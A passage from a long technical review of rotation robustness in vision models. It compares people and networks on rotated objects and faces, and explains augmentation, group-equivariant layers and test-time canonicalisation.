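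Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly read 99.4% of the original strings and the same share of the rotated ones, but it correctly predicted only 0.3% of the rotated strings from the originals. MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the highest prediction accuracy, at 6.1%. Changing the instructions had little effect.

The high reading scores show that these models could recognise the right answer when they saw it. They do not show that the models can read upside-down text. The researchers used only characters that turn into other valid characters when rotated, so the rotated strings look like ordinary upright text.

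The failure may have little to do with vision, because the models also did badly when they received the string as typed text with no image. They could not reliably swap each character and reverse the order. In Qwen3.5-VL-9B, the internal state before the answer came to resemble the state produced by reading the rotated string, but the model still tended to repeat the original.

A second set of 68 picture pairs did not use strings. Each picture looked like one thing upright and another upside down. The models identified 41% to 59% of the rotated pictures when shown them, but 9% to 26% when they had to predict the rotated view from the original. When they had to pick the rotated version from four candidates, they scored between 18% and 26%, no better than guessing. All nine models were small, so larger ones might do better.

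### Missing information or unused information

A model can fail to name a rotation because its image encoder has discarded the angle, or because its language part fails to use an angle the encoder has kept. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested the first explanation on four open models that answered rotation questions badly. They rotated a picture in steps of one degree, recorded the encoder's output each time, and fitted a weighted sum of the output values to predict the angle. The predictions were off by less than 3 degrees on average.

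The encoder's output therefore contained the angle, but the test was easy. The researchers fitted a separate formula for each picture, using 80% of the angles, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Almost every test angle was one degree away from an angle used for fitting. The formula could also use a very large set of numbers, more than three million per picture in one model. The experiment shows that an encoder's output changes smoothly as one picture turns. A language model has a harder task because it has to judge the angle of a picture it has never seen before.

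Wang, Cai and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test in the experiment with turntable photographs, fitting their formulas on some objects and testing them on others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, formulas applied to the model's state just before the answer scored 15 to 32 at telling small, medium and large rotations apart. These scores are low, but they are 17 to 19 points higher than those of the models' own answers. So both explanations are partly right for depth rotation. The models retain only rough information about the angle, and their answers don't use all of it.

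### Whether errors follow the commonest orientation

These errors may occur because models default to the orientation most common in their training data when they are uncertain. Wasif and colleagues propose this explanation for the eye charts, because an E normally points right. Niu and colleagues suggest that upright is the default answer because most photographs are upright.

Some results fit the idea that models default to an object's usual orientation. Molmo classified every picture as upright, and when Grok and Gemini misread an E, they tended to classify it as "right", its normal direction. But Claude's errors on the eye charts were mostly "down", and 80% of GPT's errors in thinking mode were "up". In RotBench's set of 300 pictures, Llama-3.2-11B correctly classified 53% of the upside-down pictures but only 28% of the upright ones.

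The turntable results suggest another cause. The models answered 90 degrees most often, but if they were falling back on the most common view of a product, they should often have answered that it had not turned. When the researchers removed the photographs, leaving only the question, the three open models still chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 97.5% of the time. Without a picture, this preference can only come from training text, where right angles and half-turns are presumably much more common than angles like 135 degrees. A model's tendency to answer with certain angles can therefore be mistaken for a visual bias.

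None of these studies counted the orientations in the models' training data, so they cannot directly test whether those orientations explain the results. The evidence for this explanation is stronger for recognition, because Dobs and colleagues reversed a network's inversion effect by training it on inverted faces. When models are asked to name an image's rotation, the most common training orientation is one of several influences, and the direction of the errors differs between models.

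### When software straightens the picture first

Many vision systems process a photograph before passing it to the recognition network. In a face-recognition system, a detector typically finds the face first. A second program then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and rotates the face until the eyes are level. The recognition network then computes an embedding from the result. The same network can therefore give very different results on inverted faces, depending on these earlier steps.

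Aligning faces before recognition can hide a network's sensitivity to inversion. The right eye of a person facing the camera appears on the left of an upright photograph and on the right of an inverted one. If the landmark program labels the eyes correctly, it can detect the 180-degree rotation and reverse it. The recognition network then receives an ordinary upright face, so the system shows no inversion effect even if the network alone would have a large one.

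Alignment can also cause failures. A landmark program that always labels the eye on the left of the picture as the person's right eye will treat an inverted face as level and leave it upside down. If the program labels the corners of the mouth as the eyes, it may distort a face that the network could have recognised.

Detection errors also lower accuracy, because a face that the detector misses never reaches the recognition network. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 inverted faces and the network identifies 54 of them. The system's accuracy is 54%, but it would be reported as 90% if the missed faces were left out.

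Software that locates people's joints often finds each person first, and it can miss someone who is lying down or upside down at that stage. It also has to tell left limbs from right ones. When a person faces the camera, their left arm is on the right side of an upright picture. Turning the picture by 180 degrees moves that arm to the left side, where it would be if the person were upright and facing away, so a network that relied on position alone would swap the arms.

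Shi and Gong measured what happens when photographs are not correctly straightened before a model uses them to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene. Many cameras store a portrait photograph sideways and attach a tag that records how to turn it. Photo-viewing software uses the tag to display the picture upright, but four of the five reconstruction models they tested did not use the tag and processed the picture sideways.

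The researchers turned three of the twelve photographs in each set sideways and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how accurately it estimated the camera positions. The score fell by 0.36 for Depth Anything 3, by 0.18 for MapAnything, and by only 0.03 to 0.06 for the other three models. In some sets, the sideways photographs also worsened the estimates for the upright ones.

These errors were hard to detect from the models' confidence scores. Depth Anything 3 assigned lower confidence to a sideways photograph than to an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons, and MapAnything did so in 62%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Standard tests had also hidden the problem. One widely used collection contains 34 sideways photographs whose original tags wrongly mark them as upright. MapAnything's test software used a list of file names to turn these photographs upright, and Depth Anything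 3's test software left out 33 of them.

Two programs that detect a photograph's orientation corrected at least 95% of the rotated photographs, but also turned 3% to 5% of the upright ones. On sets with no rotated photographs, these mistaken turns lowered every model's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.06. Correct turns could also worsen results, because they left a mixture of tall and wide pictures. The standard software for one model, π³, stretched all the pictures to the same shape, and the model's score on one group of scenes fell from 0.81 to 0.56 after the correction.

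A program that estimates the direction of gravity left all 407 upright photographs unchanged. It corrected 97% of the photographs that the researchers had turned sideways but only 15% of the upside-down ones.

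## People and networks tested on the same rotated images

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that a person would recognise most of the rotated objects that their networks misnamed. This is hard to test because a person can look at a picture for several seconds, move their eyes and change their mind, while most image networks give one answer after a single pass through their layers. The labels also differ, since most people would call a picture of a dog "dog", while a network trained on ImageNet has to choose among 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

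### Making the comparison fair

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) designed a test to reduce these differences. People chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck. The researchers added up each network's scores for all the ImageNet labels in each category, so a network whose scores were split between two breeds could still answer "dog".

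People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a mask of random noise. Recurrent processing, in which the brain's visual areas send signals back and forth, takes time. The mask should therefore interrupt much of it and leave something closer to a network's single pass, although no mask can remove recurrent processing entirely.

In the rotation experiment, a few people each saw 1,280 photographs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They handled rotation much better than VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, three networks trained on ImageNet. But the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably learned from upright copies of them. This would raise the networks' upright scores and make their drop with rotation look larger.

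The researchers also trained a network from scratch on photographs rotated to the same four angles, and it did much better than people on rotated photographs. The original networks' weakness therefore came largely from having seen too few rotated photographs. But the new network had seen as many sideways and upside-down photographs as upright ones, so its success does not show how well a network would do if, like a person, it had seen mostly upright images.

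Networks soon improved on altered pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of pictures, most of them altered by noise, blur, rotation and similar changes. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, and larger training sets helped more than newer designs. But networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture did badly on rotation, losing 50% of their accuracy when photographs were turned by 90 degrees.

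*LAION-C* (2025) reported that the best models matched or beat the best human observer on all six of its distortions, which included stickers and mosaic patterns but not rotation.

### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) saw two reasons to doubt that networks had matched human object recognition. Earlier tests used alterations such as blur, which mostly affect local detail, whereas an unusual pose changes an object's whole outline. People in those tests also had only 200 milliseconds to look at each image.

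The team collected 3D models of 51 kinds of object, including a canoe, a crib and a corkscrew, and showed them without a background. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random rotations about three axes, so most of the rotations were at least partly in depth. They chose the test pictures using EfficientNet-L2, the network that had performed best in Abbas and Deny's study. The final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet recognised and 45 rotated ones that it got wrong. The last group was smaller because EfficientNet recognised six of the objects in every pose.

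Each picture came with two possible labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The wrong label was EfficientNet's incorrect answer or, if its answer had been correct, one of its next-highest-ranked labels. For example, a picture of a stretcher came with the labels "stretcher" and "matchstick".

Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another 12 saw it for 150. A flickering coloured checkerboard then covered the screen for half a second before the two labels appeared. Each person saw 49 pictures, all of different objects. Afterwards, they repeated the same 49 with no checkerboard and no time limit, taking two seconds per picture on average.

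The researchers gave the same choices to five image networks and seven vision-language models. The last column of the table shows how much of its above-chance accuracy each group lost on rotated objects.

| | Upright | Rotated | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% | None |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% | 0.20 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% | 0.51 |
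| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% | 0.66 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% | 0.30 |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% | 0.72 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% | All |

People with unlimited time recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, but rotation cut the five image networks' above-chance accuracy by about two-thirds. The networks scored between 91% and 100% on the same kind of picture when the objects were only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the pictures does not explain the loss.

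People who had 40 milliseconds to look did about as badly on rotated objects as the image networks. But they also did worse than the networks on upright objects, so the baselines do not match. The 150-millisecond group is a better comparison because its upright score was close to the networks'. This group lost only a fifth of its above-chance accuracy when the objects were rotated. Even a short, masked look is therefore enough for people to do much better than these five networks on rotated objects.

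The viewing time at which people and networks perform equally also depends on which poses the researchers choose. EfficientNet had got almost half of the rotated pictures wrong, although it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. The image networks averaged 80.0% on the poses EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on the others. If the two kinds were mixed in their natural proportions, the networks would average about 76%, which is above the 40-millisecond group and still well below the 150-millisecond group.

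Besides having more time, people in the unlimited condition had already seen every picture once and now had the labels on the screen beside it, so they could check the picture against each label. Ollikka and colleagues expected the earlier glimpse to make little difference because the task was so easy without a time limit. The difference between 40 and 150 milliseconds is clearer evidence that time matters, because both groups were seeing the pictures for the first time.

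### Different mistakes at similar accuracy

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. To measure this, researchers use error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

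The five image networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with those of the people who had 40 milliseconds to look. Part of this difference could be noise from guessing. A person who recognises 40% of the rotated pictures and guesses the rest would score 70%, about what this group scored. Such a person's errors would largely be due to chance, so they would not match anyone else's very closely.

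A comparison of averages is less affected by this problem. The poses EfficientNet got wrong were also much harder for the other image networks, but not significantly harder for people, with or without a time limit, so the networks evidently share weaknesses that people do not have.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. All five networks labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people identified it correctly. People who saw a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds had trouble recognising it, and its shape also fits a lampshade. The networks recognised it, perhaps from the pattern on its body. The researchers based this explanation on examples they picked after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that a proper test would need to vary texture and structure separately.

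A short conference paper by Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, provides a way to check how much of the mismatch is noise. They rotated 176 3D objects in depth, showed them to 17 people, and later excluded two for poor performance during practice. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and participants chose among 16 categories. People's errors were moderately consistent with each other's but much less consistent with the networks'. If noise alone had caused the mismatch with the networks, people should have disagreed with each other just as much.

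The people in this experiment were also more accurate than the networks, but their accuracy fell in a similar way as the angle changed. Side views were difficult for both, and views from above or below were harder still. An earlier study with 89 people, *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), found that depth rotation was the hardest change for people and for two networks, followed by changes in size, image-plane rotation and changes in position. The rotations went no further than 90 degrees in either direction, so the ranking does not cover inverted objects.

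This agreement is weak evidence that people and networks work alike. A view from above hides most of what distinguishes a car from a boat, so almost any visual system would find it difficult. The individual pictures a system gets wrong are more informative.

Al-Tahan's team also found that the type of training task explained about 20% of the variation in the networks' accuracy and the number of training images about 15%, while the choice between convolutional and transformer designs made little difference. Researchers tend to use particular training methods with particular collections of images, so separating the effects of these properties would require training networks that differ in only one property at a time.

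### The exception of Gemini 1.5

Both versions of Gemini 1.5 did about as well on rotated objects as people with unlimited time, and only slightly worse on the poses EfficientNet got wrong. Unusual poses are therefore not difficult for all neural networks.

Gemini may have done well partly because, like the people with unlimited time, it could use the picture and both labels together. The five image networks could not, because they scored all 1,000 ImageNet labels before the researchers compared the scores for the two offered. This cannot be the full explanation, since GPT-4o and both Claude models also received the labels with the picture and did much worse.

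Gemini may also have been trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of objects at odd angles. The researchers made the test pictures themselves, but the 3D models were available online, so Gemini may have been trained on other views of the same objects.

Nobody outside Google can choose between these explanations without knowing what Gemini was trained on. Testing with objects that had never appeared online would rule out prior exposure to the test objects. It would not show whether Gemini's training data included more objects of other kinds at odd angles than its competitors' data did, or whether Gemini learned more from similar pictures. Only the second would be a representational gap between models.

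Small differences between the language models' scores mean little, because the scores changed with the wording of the question. On the poses that EfficientNet got wrong, a different wording lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may score differently.

### Inverted objects and two-tone faces

Three smaller comparisons used inversion. *Inversion Effects in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a student thesis, measured the inversion effects of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on Ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. The researchers chose ten categories, including cogwheels and dolphins, that covered a range of inversion effects and had consistent scores across the three networks. They then showed 100 photographs, both upright and inverted, for 100 milliseconds each to 45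 people, three of whom were excluded for unusual responses.

The networks did worse on inverted photographs, by amounts that varied with the category but not with the network's design. In people, the effect of inversion did not differ significantly between categories. The thesis nevertheless reports strong similarities between the responses of people and networks. These results are weak support for using networks to predict which objects people will find hard to recognise upside down, because the prediction was about differences between categories, which the experiment did not reliably find in people. They do not refute the prediction, because ten photographs per category may be too few to reveal a difference, and seeing a photograph in one orientation could have helped people recognise it in the other.

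Mooney faces are photographs of faces reduced to patches of pure black and white. *Stimulus-Specific Individual Differences in Holistic Perception of Mooney Faces* explains that they are useful for this research because they have no separate eyes or nose to pick out, so a viewer either sees the whole face at a glance or sees only blobs. They are a hard test for networks that rely on texture and small details.

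In the conference poster *Mooney Face Image Processing in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Compared to Humans*, Zeman, Leers and Op de Beeck (2022) tested DeepFace, a network trained to recognise faces. A network can detect more faces by labelling more images as faces, so they matched its false-alarm rate to people's. People detected 85.7% of upright faces and 57.3% of inverted ones, while DeepFace detected 62.7% and 42.3%.

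People and DeepFace both detected about a third fewer faces when the pictures were upside down. Lucky guesses would make up a larger part of the network's lower scores, so its real loss was probably somewhat greater than people's. DeepFace also had a slight tendency to miss the same faces as people. It evidently used more than texture. Zeman and colleagues conclude that networks can process images holistically, but an inversion effect alone is poor evidence of this, even in people.

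In *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025) removed texture by showing objects as clouds of dots that turned about a vertical axis for three seconds. Forty-seven people saw the objects upside down and another 55 saw them upright. Inversion lowered people's accuracy, but they still did better than two networks that received the dots' 3D coordinates. The networks' training varied the size, position and number of dots but not the orientation, so their weakness may again come from a lack of exposure to inverted objects. The three-second displays were longer than the two seconds people typically took in Ollikka's unlimited condition, so extra time does not always remove the effect of inversion.

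### What extra viewing time provides

Ollikka's participants recognised many more rotated objects when they saw them for 150 milliseconds than for 40. The simplest explanation is that the longer look let them gather more evidence. Neural signals are noisy, and coarse and fine details reach the visual cortex at different times. More evidence would help most when a picture is hard to recognise, as a rotated object usually is. The results fit this explanation but do not test it. Researchers could do so by blurring upright objects until people found them as hard to recognise at 40 milliseconds as rotated ones. If extra time then helped both equally, no special process for rotated objects would be needed to explain the benefit.

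Recurrent processing within the visual system is another possible explanation, and it fits the timing. Signals travel mainly forwards for about the first 80 milliseconds, so a mask after 40 milliseconds could interrupt recurrent processing, while a mask after 150 would leave time for some of it. Exchanges between the visual system and other parts of the brain, including those that control eye movements, seem to start too late to explain the improvement seen at 150 milliseconds, but they could have helped people when they had unlimited time.

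Brain recordings give this idea some support. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* (2026), Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 adults who saw 60 objects at eight angles in the image plane. They trained a classifier to identify the objects from brain activity at seven of the angles, then tested it on the eighth. The classifier could succeed only if some of the activity stayed similar when the object turned.

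The classifier began to succeed about 92 milliseconds after an object appeared and performed best at 192 milliseconds. A classifier trained and tested on the same angle performed best at 116 milliseconds. When the pictures appeared 20 times a second instead of five, the late peak for rotated objects was no longer obvious. Moerel and her co-authors suggest that the next picture interrupted recurrent processing. But the faster rate also weakened the information about objects at a fixed angle, so it may simply have degraded the signal.

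*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that people were slowest on the shape judgments that a feedforward network could solve only in its later layers (r = 0.80). The network has no recurrent connections, so a slow human response is not by itself evidence of recurrent processing.

People might also turn the object upright in their minds before naming it. This idea comes from experiments in which people judged whether two unfamiliar shapes made of cubes were identical or mirror images. Response times rose steadily with the angle between the shapes, as if people were mentally rotating one of them at about 60 degrees per second. At that speed, the extra 110 milliseconds in Ollikka's experiment would allow a turn of less than 7 degrees. People might keep rotating a remembered image after the mask appears, but then exposure time would matter only because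 it affects how good that memory is.

In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) let people turn one of the cube shapes with a joystick, hiding it while it moved. Participants made an average of 1.05 turns before answering, and usually stopped within 45 degrees of a match. The researchers infer that people can also rotate objects mentally in a few large jumps, rather than steadily. Such jumps could be faster than 60 degrees per second, but the task still differs from naming an object. Mirror-image shapes have the same parts, so a viewer has to compare how those parts are arranged in space. Naming a canoe often doesn't require working out which way it points.

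*An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of 'Stopped Processing'* (Reeves, 2008) describes an experiment by De Caro and Reeves in which people saw a line drawing of a common object for about 16 milliseconds, followed after a varying delay by a mask. They then judged whether a name and an arrow matched the object's identity and orientation. The delay they needed to identify an object was the same at every angle, apart from a slight advantage for upright drawings. The delay they needed to judge its orientation grew as the object turned away from upright, and was longest at 135 degrees. Reeves also argues against the idea that viewers mentally turn an object upright to recognise it, because they would not know which way to turn it until they had recognised it.

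Some people with brain damage can recognise objects at many angles but cannot tell which way up the objects are. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* (Harris, 2024) reviews such cases, most of which involve damage to the right parietal lobe. Recognition therefore cannot always depend on first working out an object's orientation and correcting for it.

These findings do not explain why rotation made briefly shown, masked pictures harder to recognise in Lawson and Jolicoeur's study. The tasks differed, and viewers may find it easier to accept or reject a given name for a poorly seen object than to produce one themselves. A further difficulty is that mentally rotating the objects in Ollikka's pictures would not recover parts that rotation in depth had hidden.

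## Learning rotation tolerance and building it in

Ollikka's participants recognised canoes and cribs at angles from which they had probably never seen them. They may have generalised from the many other objects they had seen at odd angles. If networks can do this too, training them on rotated images of a few categories should make them tolerate rotation in all the others. Otherwise, engineers have to train on rotated images of every category, build rotation tolerance into the network, or turn each image upright before the network processes it.

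### Rotating some categories and testing others

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They rotated copies of each image to evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the copies except the upright ones of a single digit, such as 5.

With eight angles, a convolutional network, a transformer and a plain network without convolution all did considerably worse on the upright 5s than on new pictures of the kinds they had seen. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did. The test is harsh because every upright digit in training had a label other than 5.

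Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found a similar limit in image datasets where a few categories have many pictures and most have few (*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*). Even when the researchers balanced the data, the networks were much less invariant in the small categories to changes such as new lighting.

Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found more transfer, but only to certain views. They trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as 50 model aeroplanes. The training images showed between 10 and 40 of the objects in every three-dimensional orientation, and the rest in only a narrow range. They then tested whether the networks could identify the objects shown in the narrow range when these appeared in orientations outside it. Chance accuracy was 2%.

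Accuracy rose when more aeroplanes appeared in every orientation, although the total number of pictures stayed at 200,000. Most of the improvement was on views that look like image-plane rotations of a training view. The networks also handled small turns away from a training view, and views with the same outline as one, such as an aeroplane seen from behind after training from the front. On the remaining views, accuracy stayed at or below chance. Four network designs, including a transformer, gave the same pattern.

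Some of the benefit carried over between categories. Seeing aeroplanes in every orientation helped networks recognise restricted shapes made of cubes, and vice versa. But the transfer was often weak, and Cooper and his co-authors deliberately counted an orientation as a success even if accuracy there was only just above chance.

They suggest that it works through shared features. A unit that learns to detect a wing tip at many angles on the unrestricted aeroplanes will also detect it on the others. They support this with the finding that units whose responses stayed stable across orientations for one group of objects also tended to be stable for the other. This process may fail for rotation in depth because such rotation hides some features and reveals new ones.

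### Why convolution handles shifts but not rotations

Convolution lets a network find an eyebrow anywhere in the frame but not at every angle, and two equations show why. Write w ⋆ x for the map of responses that filter w produces on picture x, T for a shift and R for a rotation. Then

w ⋆ (Tx) = T(w ⋆ x)

w ⋆ (Rx) = R((R⁻¹w) ⋆ x).

The first line means that when the picture shifts, the responses shift with it and otherwise stay the same. In the second line, R⁻¹w is the filter rotated in the opposite direction to the picture. Rotating the picture therefore gives the responses that this rotated filter would have given to the original picture. If the network has no such filter, later layers receive a pattern they have not learned.

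Many convolutional networks end by averaging each filter's responses over all positions, which removes the effect of a shift. Perin and Deny prove that such a network generalises perfectly to unseen shifts, but there is no such guarantee for rotations. A network whose last layer reads each position separately loses the guarantee even for shifts. In practice, the averaging network made only small errors on rotated digits. Perin and Deny speculate that it picks up local similarities between rotated copies, but their theory does not fully explain the result.

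### When a network can fill in a missing orientation

That theory applies to extremely wide networks, for which training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler procedure called kernel regression. The network's design determines a similarity score, or kernel, for any two pictures. Kernel regression labels a new picture by combining the labels of the training pictures according to these scores.

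Perin and Deny take one picture from each of two classes and rotate each to N evenly spaced angles. They label one class +1 and the other −1, arrange the 2N pictures alternately in a circle, remove one and predict its label. If the similarity of two pictures depends only on how far apart they are in the circle, the error is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ ÷ ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The pattern of similarities around the circle can be split into slow and fast waves, and each λ is the strength of one wave. λ_N is the strength of the fastest wave, which alternates between the two classes, and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all the waves. The predicted label is correct if ε is below 1.

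The smallest case has only upright and inverted copies of two digits, say a 4 and a 7. Suppose each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to its own inverted copy and 0.2 to each picture of the other digit. The four λ values are then 2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. The fastest wave has the value 1.2, so ε = 0.83 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 0.53, and the network labels the missing picture correctly. If the similarity is instead 0.2 to the inverted copy and 0.5 to each picture of the other digit, the values are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. ε then rises to about 2.5, and the network labels the missing picture incorrectly.

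The network succeeds if the classes are far enough apart and the rotated copies of each picture are close enough together. Adding angles helps because it gives the missing picture closer neighbours. The network still relies on resemblance and has not learned the general rule that a digit stays the same digit when rotated. Consistent with this, accuracy in the experiments rose gradually as the number of angles increased. Faces are a hard case because two people's upright faces usually look more alike than one person's upright and inverted face.

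The theory assumes that the similarity scores stay fixed during training, but in real networks they change as the network learns new features. Its predictions matched small networks trained on digits, though Perin and Deny accept that other networks might learn a symmetry properly. The units in Cooper and colleagues' networks may have partly learned one. Even so, neither study gives reason to expect that training a network on rotated mugs will make it recognise inverted faces.

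### Training on rotated copies

The simplest remedy is rotation augmentation, in which the training program turns each picture by a random angle and keeps its label. The angles need to cover the full range of orientations the network will be used on, since random tilts of up to 40 degrees did not remove the inversion effect in Yovel's networks. *REViT* (2026) reports that adding rotated and shifted copies raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 81.25% to 91.67%.

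Augmentation can also reduce accuracy on upright pictures. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trained VMamba, a network that scans a picture as sequences of patches, on 100 categories of photographs. Training with rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction lowered its accuracy on upright photographs from 87.96% to 86.50%. Its accuracy still varied between 85.00% and 86.50% across the four quarter-turns, so the network was not fully invariant.

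Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, found that rotating training images reduced accuracy much more when they trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from random weights on nine image datasets. Adding random quarter-turns lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points on average, while tilts of up to 30 degrees lowered it by only about 2 points. The test images were not rotated, so these figures don't show how much the augmentation helps with rotated images.

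Quarter-turns lowered scores by anywhere from half a point for food to 14.9 points for office and household objects. This may be because orientation helps to identify a chair but not a plate of food seen from above. However, the three collections whose scores fell by about a point or less were also the three largest, so the larger amount of data may have limited the drop instead.

### Building four orientations into each layer

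A group-equivariant layer learns one filter, applies it in several built-in orientations and keeps the responses separate. For example, a filter that adds the two upper pixels of a 2 × 2 patch and subtracts the two lower ones responds when the patch is brighter at the top. Rotating this filter in quarter-turns gives three more filters, which respond to patches that are brighter on the left, at the bottom and on the right.

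Suppose the upper pixels of a patch are 4 and 3, and the lower ones are 1 and 0. The first response is (4 + 3) − (1 + 0) = 6. A quarter-turn counter-clockwise changes the upper pixels to 3 and 0, and the lower ones to 4 and 1.

| Patch | Bright top | Bright left | Bright bottom | Bright right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Turned 90° counter-clockwise | −2 | 6 | 2 | −6 |

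The turned patch produces the same four numbers, shifted one place along, with the last moved to the front. In a full-size picture, each number becomes a map of responses, and the maps turn as well.

The next layer has to preserve this pattern. In the network built by Hölzl and colleagues, the weight between an input orientation and an output orientation depends only on the turn between them:

y[r_out] = Σ W[(r_in − r_out) mod 4] x[r_in].

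Many networks set negative responses to zero, which leaves (6, 2, 0, 0) for the original patch and (0, 6, 2, 0) for the turned one. If W is (1, 2, 0, 0), each output is the response in its own orientation plus twice the response in the next. The outputs are (10, 2, 0, 12) and (12, 10, 2, 0), again the same numbers shifted by one place. Turning the patch therefore produces the same shift after any number of these layers.

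At the end, the designer can combine the four orientations in a way that ignores their order, for instance by taking the largest number. This makes the answer invariant to quarter-turns but discards information about orientation. Alternatively, the designer can pass all four to the final layer in order. Hölzl and his co-authors tried both. The table gives the percentage correct on ordinary test pictures for five of the nine collections and the average of all nine.

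| Pictures | Ordinary ConvNeXt | With rotated copies | Four-rotation, order discarded | Four-rotation, order kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 29.1 | 16.0 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| Office and household objects | 54.7 | 39.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 |
| Scenes | 35.8 | 25.1 | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| Food | 69.4 | 68.9 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Tissue slides | 83.2 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Average of all nine | 57.3 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 |

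Keeping the order gave a gain of 10.26 points over the ordinary network, and discarding it reduced that gain by 4.97 points. The loss was greatest for scenes, where the invariant network did worse than an ordinary one, and negligible for food and tissue slides. Orientation evidently helps to identify a scene, since the sky is above and the ground below, and it is the only way to tell some images apart, such as a 6 and a 9.

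The highest-scoring version is not guaranteed to recognise rotated pictures. Its final layer learns from upright photographs which orientation to expect in which place, and inverting a photograph shifts everything two places. Its 10-point gain shows that sharing filters across orientations helps a network learn from few examples. Only the version that discards the order of the orientations is guaranteed to give the same answer after any quarter-turn.

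The advantage also shrinks with more training data, falling by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in the number of pictures. After both networks had first trained on ImageNet, the four-rotation network was 2.84 points worse than the ordinary one. It has a sixth of the parameters and needs 37% fewer arithmetic operations, but it processed pictures at less than half the ordinary network's speed until the team reorganised the calculation to make the speeds equal.

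Tests on rotated pictures show the gain in robustness more directly. On rotated digits, *REViT* reports scores of 94.7% for an ordinary convolutional network, 98.21% for one with four built-in orientations and 98.5% for one with eight. The equivariant version of VMamba scored between 88.44% and 88.58% in all its tests, with no loss on upright photographs. *Quick ViTs* (2025) reports that its invariant transformers were also substantially more robust to 45-degree rotations.

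A designer can build in tolerance only to a change that is known in advance and that acts on the picture itself. This includes rotation in the image plane but not rotation in depth, which reveals hidden surfaces.

### Turning the picture upright first

A third remedy, called canonicalisation, leaves the recognition network unchanged. A program rotates the picture to various angles, scores how typical each version looks, and passes the most typical one to the network. This resembles the idea that people mentally rotate an object before naming it.

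Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared about twenty ways of scoring the versions in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. The best scores measured how close a version's embedding was to those of the training pictures. The team tried 17 angles for each picture in a set of ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds at random rotations. Scoring by closeness to the training pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Scoring by the network's confidence in its answer barely helped (48.3%), while averaging its answers over 16 angles gave 54.9%.

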